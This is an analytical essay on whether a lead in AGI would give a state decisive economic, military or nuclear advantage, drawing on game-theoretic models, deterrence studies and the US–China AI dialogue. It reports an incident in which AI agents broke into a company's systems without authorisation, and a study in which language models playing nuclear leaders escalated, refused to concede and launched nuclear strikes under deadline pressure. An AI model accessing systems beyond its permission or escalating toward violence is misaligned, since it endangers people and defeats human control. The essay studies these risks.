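Secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery either. The British intelligence agency GCHQ invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages, and kept it secret, but academics later worked it out for themselves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that a capable AI could find other secret methods without stealing any documents. A follower whose AI was only slightly worse than the leader's might therefore rediscover many of the leader's weapons technologies, especially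 once it knew that they worked.

### When a lead grows instead of shrinking

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would grow by itself. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's gains produce further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model tracks how much better the leader's AI is, how much more widely the leader uses it, and how much more hardware it has.

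If hardware is plentiful and the original head start has ended, two equations describe the rest:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz and dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in the quality of AI and z is the gap in its use, both measured as logarithms. The coefficient β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and ρ measures how much AI use grows as the AI improves. The two λ coefficients are negative if followers catch up by copying. In that case the lead grows only if β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z, meaning that learning from use outweighs copying.

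Suppose, with invented numbers, that both λ coefficients are −0.2. If β and ρ are each 0.1, copying shrinks a twofold lead in both quality and use to 1.4-fold after seven years. If β and ρ are each 0.3, the lead grows to fourfold in the same time. An intelligence explosion makes λₓ positive, and the lead then grows even if nobody learns anything from using the AI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different coefficients. In about half of them, the leader's income per person was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two sides converged. The rest diverged so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The length of the lead mattered less than the strength of the feedback. Among the simulations where investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three to 24 months raised the share with a 100-fold gap from 46% to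 62%.

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so more than 60% of the simulations assumed some form of intelligence explosion from the start. Of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included this assumption. The model also assumes that AGI can do all human work and that people keep control of it.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear, much longer than the months Aschenbrenner describes. A follower would notice it growing. But when the follower waited to act until the leader was five times as rich, even the strongest measures in the study prevented the gap in only 12% of cases with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of cases without one.

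Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey. It would still affect a war, because a state with five times its rival's income that spent the same share on weapons could buy five times as many. Under Lanchester's square law, that would make up for each weapon being 25 times less effective.

### A six-month lead in the laboratory and in the field

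Faster research makes a fixed lead in time more valuable. Suppose the follower makes every discovery six months after the leader. If research becomes ten times faster for both, the follower's weapons designs will be behind by as much progress as now takes five years.

Soldiers cannot use a design until a factory has built it, so production time matters too:

advantage in the field = pace × (research lead + follower's production time − leader's production time)

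The table applies this formula, with the advantage measured in years of progress at today's pace. The last column counts from when the leader's research speeds up.

| Pace of research | Leader's production time | Follower's production time | Leader's advantage in the field | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | None | None | 0.5 years | Already |
| Tenfold | None | None | 5 years | After 6 months |
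| Today's | 2 years | 2 years | 0.5 years | Already |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 2 years | 5 years | After 30 months |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 18 months | None | – |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 1 year | Follower 5 years ahead | After 24 months |

A two-year production time postpones the leader's advantage without reducing it, but the delay still helps the follower. When the leader's first AGI-designed weapons reach its troops, the follower's researchers have been working at the tenfold pace for 18 months and have made 15 years' worth of design progress. They know roughly what is coming and can already field any countermeasure that needs only new software.

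In the last two rows, the follower has the faster factories. It cancels the leader's advantage if it builds weapons six months sooner, and ends up ahead if it builds them a year sooner, although it never leads in research. China's manufacturing strength could therefore offset an American lead in AI of several months.

If research ran ten times as fast, a country would need a lead of two to three years to gain the 20-to-30-year technological advantage that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be enough only if research ran 40 to 60 times as fast. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on weapons that need little or no production, especially cyberattacks. The Gulf War comparison also overstates the effect of technology, because the coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war and its crews were much better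 trained.

AGI might shorten production times, but its own infrastructure takes years to build. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 15 months to 5.5 years for a data centre. The side in the lead can avoid some of the wait by installing new software on drones it already has, which would favour whichever side had bought the most drones beforehand.

### Why better AI may not win wars

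In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the first state to have AGI could gain much military advantage from it. He argues that armies already protect themselves against clever enemies by being unpredictable. If a defender decides by coin toss whether to guard the northern or the southern pass, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will guess right only half the time. He adds that Germany's defeat of France in 1940, often cited as a triumph of strategy, was a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

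The coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker can't see which pass the defender is guarding. Pruet and his co-authors describe another way intelligence could matter more than Weisiger allows. Some moves in war look good at first but turn out badly several steps later, such as moving supplies to a place the enemy can cut off. A planner who looks eight moves ahead can set a trap that an opponent looking only six moves ahead cannot recognise. The benefit of better AI could therefore arrive abruptly, once the AI can look further ahead than a typical trap takes to unfold.

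Weisiger also argues that resupply would limit an automated army, since any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target. He thinks that the gap between advanced and backward armies would widen, but that an advanced army without AGI would fall behind less than people expect, because much of the benefit of fast AI comes well before AGI.

People with government experience also stress how hard it is to put AI to use. Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, most of them current or former US officials and heads of national laboratories. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, complained that decision-makers hear both that AI will end humanity and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. None of the 18 was confident that they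 could predict how AI would affect international security.

All four authors and one of the people they interviewed work for OpenAI, which sells AI to governments and benefits if officials believe that slow adoption is their main problem and that they need closer contact with AI laboratories. The point about adoption is still credible, because it also implies that owning the best model matters less than AI companies like to suggest. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion for a world in which AI remains brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. It argues that a narrow lead would be decisive only if AI reached superintelligence, and that otherwise governments should spend more on spreading the AI they have.

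Stokes lists five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control over the AI, and political upheaval. The last two could easily hurt the country that develops AGI first. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a recognisable moment. A government cannot plan around a lead it doesn't know it has, and it might take terrible risks if it wrongly believes it is ahead.

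Even a monopoly on a weapon does not guarantee political control. The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built partly from stolen designs. In those years the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Weisiger makes the same point about Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming military superiority but could not establish the governments it wanted. A state with AGI might be more ruthless, or might govern conquered territory with machines, so these cases do not prove that it would also fail to gain control.

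### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A country has second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. This capability is why nuclear powers avoid attacking each other directly, and it is the hardest test for any claim of a decisive strategic advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider three ways AI might remove this capability: finding and destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the command network, and improving missile defence. They think AI probably won't remove it. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they also believe that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its power to coerce others.

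Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, sets a demanding standard for such a strike, requiring the attacker to destroy almost all missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying all 100, it needs a 99.99% chance against each.

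#### Submarines

To destroy a submarine, the attacker must know where it is at the moment of the attack. An hour after the last sighting, a submarine moving quietly at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres. After a day, that area grows to 155,000 square kilometres. An AGI would have to follow every submarine on patrol continuously and keep a weapon close to each one. If it lost track of even one, dozens of warheads could survive.

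Pruet and colleagues take undersea detection seriously. Researchers already use AI to pick out the faint magnetic disturbance of a steel hull and to combine signals from different kinds of sensor. Better superconductors would make magnetic sensors more sensitive, though no AI-led breakthrough has been confirmed. But the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor that is ten times as sensitive detects a submarine only about 2.2 times as far away. The attacker would therefore still need a vast number of sensors.

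A navy can respond by sending out decoys, jamming or cutting the sensors, and keeping its submarines in waters it controls. But a submarine's hull stays in service for about 40 years, while an enemy can replace sensors every few years. Pruet and colleagues imagine, for illustration, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. Before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level its designers expected at the end of the boat's life. A slower acceleration would also be a problem for a boat designed for the 2080s.

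#### Mobile launchers and silos

A truck that carries a nuclear missile is easier to see than a submarine, but it can move while the attack is on its way. If an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can end up 20 kilometres from where it started. The attacker needs satellites or drones that never lose sight of any truck, along with weapons that can change course in flight or arrive within minutes.

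The Gulf War is a less encouraging precedent for an attacker. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks with complete control of the air, and the US Air Force's later survey found no firm proof that the aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI can search far more images than people can. But a defender can still hide launchers in tunnels, build dummies that look and move like real ones, and blind or shoot down satellites.

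Missile silos do not move, so they are easy to find. But their owner may see an attack coming and launch the missiles before it arrives. To prevent that, the attacker would have to destroy the missiles within minutes or also deceive the early-warning system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), suggest that small autonomous drones might attack the weapons and their command posts very quickly. They add that a rival's belief that its forces had become visible could undermine deterrence, even if the belief was false.

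#### Command networks

A cyberattack would have to block launch orders on every channel, including radio, satellite, cable and aircraft, until other weapons had destroyed the missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an adversary's AI could pose new threats to command and control, although AI can also strengthen the defence. A lead of months would matter most in this kind of attack because it doesn't require a factory.

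Weisiger replies that AGI has no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, did cross one, probably on infected USB sticks, but that operation took years and sabotaged one plant. To disable a nuclear command network, an attacker would have to succeed everywhere on the same day, without a rehearsal, because the enemy might notice it and repair the flaw.

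Countries can also arrange to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a partly automated system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a 2019 proposal for the United States to develop a similar system with AI. Such a system makes a cyberattack on the leadership nearly useless, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war that no person had decided on. A state that feared a rival's AGI might accept this risk.

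#### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner supports his claim with Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. The same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through, enough to destroy three cities. A country attempting a disarming strike would need to stop much more than 99% of the missiles fired back at it, or destroy most of them before they were launched.

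Defenders also have to deal with decoys, because in space a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. If each of 300 warheads comes with ten convincing decoys and each object requires two interceptors, the defender needs 6,600 interceptors. Robot factories could build that many, but only after an industrial explosion had begun, and satellites would detect the launch sites long before they were complete. Present production is far below that level, as America's shortage of interceptors after the 2026 war with Iran shows.

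The rival could use the time to build more missiles, or weapons that fly under the defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that the superpowers considered missile defence so dangerous to deterrence that they restricted it in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002, so no such treaty limits an AI-designed defence today.

#### All three together

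Critics of Winter-Levy and Lalwani can reasonably answer the objection that no single method is perfect by arguing that an attacker would combine methods. The table shows the effect of two such combined attacks on a hypothetical arsenal of 1,000 warheads.

| | Strong attack | Near-perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed before launch | 95%, leaving 50 | 99%, leaving 10 |
| Survivors that never receive an order | 50%, leaving 25 | 90%, leaving 1 |
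| Launched warheads shot down | 80%, leaving 5 | 95%, leaving 0.05 |

The strong attack ends with five nuclear explosions in the attacker's own country, while the near-perfect one leaves about a 5% chance of a single explosion there. None of the three methods has to be perfect to reach that 5% figure, but all of them have to work as planned. If the submarine sensors fail and 200 warheads survive at sea, about one gets through even if everything else works, and about ten get through if the cyberattack also fails.

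The attacker could practise part of this by quietly tracking submarines for months, but it could never rehearse the whole attack. Its leader would have to trust an AI's estimate that an untried attack would work, and millions of people could die if the estimate was wrong. This uncertainty is the strongest reason to side with Winter-Levy and Lalwani when the lead is a few months and the opponent is Russia or China. Their "probably" is less convincing if the lead is several years and includes an industrial explosion. A country with a few dozen warheads and no submarines on patrol would be in danger much earlier.

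### Who gains when machines replace people

A large population has long been a military asset, and automation would reduce its value. In the example below, three invented countries each recruit up to 1% of their people and spend 2% of their output on machines that cost $50,000 a year each to buy and maintain. The size of each country's force is limited by whichever runs out first, people or machines.

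| Country | Population | Yearly output | Machines in the field with one person each | Machines in the field with one person per 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populous | 100 million | $2 trillion | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Industrial | 50 million | $5 trillion | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Small and rich | 5 million | $0.5 trillion | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The populous country starts with the largest force. Once one person can supervise 20 machines, the industrial country's force is two and a half times the size of the populous country's. The small country quadruples its force and gains on the populous one, but its force is still a tenth the size of the industrial country's in both columns. Automation lets the small country make up for a shortage of soldiers by buying machines, but it doesn't make the country a great power.

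This calculation leaves out some weaknesses of small rich states. Most of them import their chips and drones, so a supplier could cut them off in a war, and a few missiles could destroy their power plants and data centres. Scharre is more optimistic about weaker parties, because cheap drones and AI have already let smaller states and armed groups hit American forces far behind the front. But inflicting losses on a great power is much easier than defeating it.

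The cost of the AI itself could change this ranking. If useful military AI requires far more computing power than anyone has used so far, Pruet and colleagues expect that only the United States and perhaps China could afford it, and other countries would risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If it is cheap, even small groups might develop dangerous weapons. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains a similar disagreement about whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

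China is in the best position of the large industrial states if hardware decides the outcome, because it makes most of the parts for small drones and can build power stations quickly. The United States is better placed if the quality of AI and the number of advanced chips matter more. Russia relies more on its supply of soldiers than either country does, so it has the most to lose from automation in a conventional war and the most reason to rely on its nuclear weapons.

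## What games and simulated crises show about a race for AGI

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AGI has a reason to act first. The advantage may never come, and probably wouldn't against a nuclear power, but believing in it is enough to change what the government does. Game theorists have worked out when such beliefs lead two countries to race or to sabotage each other. Their models suggest that the countries will cooperate only if both see the same danger and can check on each other.

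### Why a state might attack before AGI exists

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, while a pre-emptive attack is a response to an enemy attack that seems about to begin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that analysts since Thucydides have seen shifts in power from uneven growth as a cause of war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally strong rivals dispute something worth 100, and that each would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. The country that is behind in AI has an even chance of winning a war today, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to it. Peace is worth 50 to it if the two stay equal, but only 10 if the leader obtains AGI and dictates the terms. If the chance of the leader doing so is q, waiting is worth 50 − 40q. A government that puts q at 40% does better to wait, which is worth 34, while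 one that puts it at 60% does better to attack, because waiting is worth only 26.

A persuasive forecast could be enough to turn peace into war, even if neither side's forces change. The leading state could promise to share the benefits of AGI, but the trailing state could not hold a much stronger state to that promise. The two governments may also disagree about who is ahead, because they cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a cyberattack could weaken one side without its knowledge, so both might enter a war expecting to win.

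If the losses from war rise from 20 to 60, attacking is worth −10 to the follower, which is worse than submitting to the leader, so the follower waits whatever it believes about AGI. Nuclear weapons raise those losses far more. A nuclear power that fears falling behind therefore has more reason to try covert sabotage than open war, because sabotage brings smaller losses and is easier to deny.

### Racing or taking care

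*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies a milder conflict in which two countries compete but don't attack each other. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety, without knowing what the other will choose. The RAND researchers assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both see the benefits and risks the same way.

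The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war.

The table shows what a country can expect under three sets of invented numbers. In the first, A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 10. The smaller prize reduces A to 50, and the greater danger raises c to 30.

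| Own choice | Rival's choice | First case | Smaller prize | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Fast | Careful | 74 | 34 | 54 |
| Careful | Fast | 26 | 16 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 25 | 30 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful. If the prize is smaller or the danger greater, the race becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by copying its rival. Mutual caution and mutual racing are then both Nash equilibria, meaning neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

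Abraham and colleagues show that the dilemma arises when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone, before counting the danger. It is the increase in the country's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in payoff between coming first and second. In the first case that is 0.3 × 80 = 24, compared with a loss of 10.

Even when the danger is greater than the gain from racing, a country needs some confidence that its rival will be careful. The required confidence is that gain divided by c, which is 24/30, or 80%, in the greater-danger case. If c were 60, it would be 40%. Both governments must also recognise the danger. If one thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will race, and the first then does best by racing too.

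Caution looks especially useless against a racing rival because the game assumes that both countries suffer the full harm, c, once either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. If they instead suffer it only when a country that cut corners wins, a careful country reduces the danger by having some chance of winning. With the prizes in the first case, caution then becomes the better response to a racing rival once c exceeds 120, which is more than winning is worth. A government that took the risk of human extinction seriously might well set c that high.

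### What changes as AGI gets closer

Governments can change pace as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when:

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what each country earns per round when both are careful, and F is what a country earns when it alone goes fast. In the first case the bracket equals 14. C must then exceed F by at least 1.6 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and by at least 14 if the chance is 50%. Forecasts of AGI within a year or two, such as those from November 2026, would therefore make cooperation harder if governments believed them.

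The threat of retaliation can help keep both countries careful. Suppose they agree to be careful, but each will race in every later round if either breaks the agreement. Each earns 3 points per round when both are careful and 2 when both race, while a country that races alone earns 5. With the other numbers from the first case, the agreement holds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round. It fails at 50%, because a country that cheats has a good chance of winning before retaliation does it much harm.

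This agreement also depends on countries earning more from ordinary AI when both are careful than when both race. Accidents and a public backlash could make racing less profitable than being careful, but the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that racing pays well too.

Philip Root, also writing for RAND, models a competition in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. Conditions for cooperation, which would take the form of nonproliferation, can appear once the model includes dangers that build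 up for everyone, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology.

The RAND papers differ on whether playing the game repeatedly helps countries cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that it can, provided nobody knows which round will be the last. If everyone knows, neither country fears retaliation in the final round, so both race in it. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A race with a widely expected finishing date would be closer to the case where the last round is known. Both papers agree that a large shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate, though neither measures how large the real danger is.

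Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. Speed might help by leaving less time for a preventive attack. For example, if the chance of an attack is 5% in each year of waiting for AGI, the total chance is about 40% over ten years but only 10% over two. But if the faster race raises the yearly chance to 25%, the total over two years is 44%, slightly more than over the slower ten. The games suggest that a faster race would raise the yearly risk, but they don't show by how much.

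### Checking whether a rival is racing

Governments would more easily trust an agreement if they could see what the other side's chips were doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to AI chips that would let others verify how each chip has been used and will be used. Two blocs that don't trust each other could each supply one processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors' outputs disagreed.

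Inspectors would also examine a random sample of new chips for tampering. If the tests work and inspectors check one chip in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered chip when there are 1,000, and more than a 99% chance when there are 5,000. Sampling would help against secret training programmes, which need large numbers of chips, but much less against someone extracting a finished model, because compromising a single device might be enough. The scheme would also have to account for powerful chips made without the extra processor and require an international body to oversee production.

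### How people and language models behave in simulated crises

A RAND exercise suggests that officials think about quantities similar to those in a payoff table, even though they rarely make decisions by filling one in. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised a US president after intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

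Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. How large participants thought the prize and the shared danger were thus influenced their advice much as the model predicts. But China's actions were scripted, so the exercise could not show whether any of this advice would have worked.

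Kenneth Payne of King's College London used language models instead of people in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk.

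On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

The taboo against using nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides were known for doing what they said. Even under acute pressure, no model conceded or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

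Deadlines had a large effect on who won. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75%. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. A state that expects its rival to have AGI by a certain date would be in a similar position. But each model played only 12 games against the others, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines.

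These results do not predict what human leaders would do. A language model cannot die in a nuclear war, has no voters or generals to answer to, and learned about war from text. Every game produced a winner, usually by knockout, whereas leaders have ended real crises by compromise, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He argues that such simulations need careful calibration against human reasoning. His results are more relevant to governments that might ask language models for advice in a crisis, although newer models may behave differently.

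### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the fear of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They could secretly spoil a training run or physically damage the data centres.

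Sabotage can deter a race even if it sometimes fails. In the table's first case, a country gains 14 by racing alone. Suppose that successful sabotage removes its extra chance of winning and causes another 10 in damage. If the rival is certain to attempt sabotage, racing is no longer worthwhile when the attempt has more than about a 41% chance of success.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised the proposal, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the three, developed the criticism. The main objection is that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Governments also have poor information about each other's AI programmes, and no clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance.

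A defender of MAIM can reply that a saboteur only has to delay the leader until others catch up, which requires much less damage than destroying the programme. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also argues that a rival would probably have time to notice if the move to superintelligence took months or years. A sudden breakthrough could still surprise the rival, but it would depart from the fairly steady progress so far.

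This reply is more convincing about time than about the lack of a clear line. METR and Anthropic both had access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026, yet disagreed about whether its models might already have crossed the company's threshold for doubled progress. A foreign intelligence service would know much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that analysts detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 20% of other cases. Two out of three alarms would then be false, and a government that attacked after every alarm would often hit a country that was making no such bid.

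### Preparing to come second

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself less vulnerable by protecting its AI industry against disruption and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to restrict the pace of AI. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

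In the game, this raises B, the payoff for coming second. If B rises from 20 to 70 in the first case, the gain from racing alone falls from 24 to 9, which is less than the shared loss of 10. Mutual caution then becomes stable without either country threatening an attack. But both countries need this protection, because an unprotected rival would still have reason to race.

The two strategies conflict because MAIM works only if rivals can damage each other's data centres, and Rideout is meant to prevent such damage. A country with well-protected data centres might also be more willing to race, which would worry its rival.

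Rideout's main weakness is that it does not slow AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that humanity could lose control of AI, and protection against a foreign enemy would do little to prevent that. Supporters can answer that a country which expects to survive coming second has less reason to cut corners on safety. They can also say that resilience is useful whoever gets AGI first, whereas sabotage requires good information about the rival. The first argument is sound if fear of the other country is the main reason for haste, but companies also race each other for customers and investment.

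### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China began limited cooperation on AI in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

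The incident channel addresses a danger in Payne's simulation, where only one side knows that an escalation was an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo considers such unauthorised access a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

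Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify the other side. The September announcement settled none of this. It did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would need a way to check what it was told.

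The agreement does not limit the pace of AI or let either country inspect the other's chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

The talks could still help the two governments reach a common view of the danger, one of the RAND model's conditions for cooperation. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report from 11 November, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said the dialogue now existed, but described the incident channel as something the governments were still setting up. In the quoted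 remarks, he did not say whether the round of talks planned for November had taken place.
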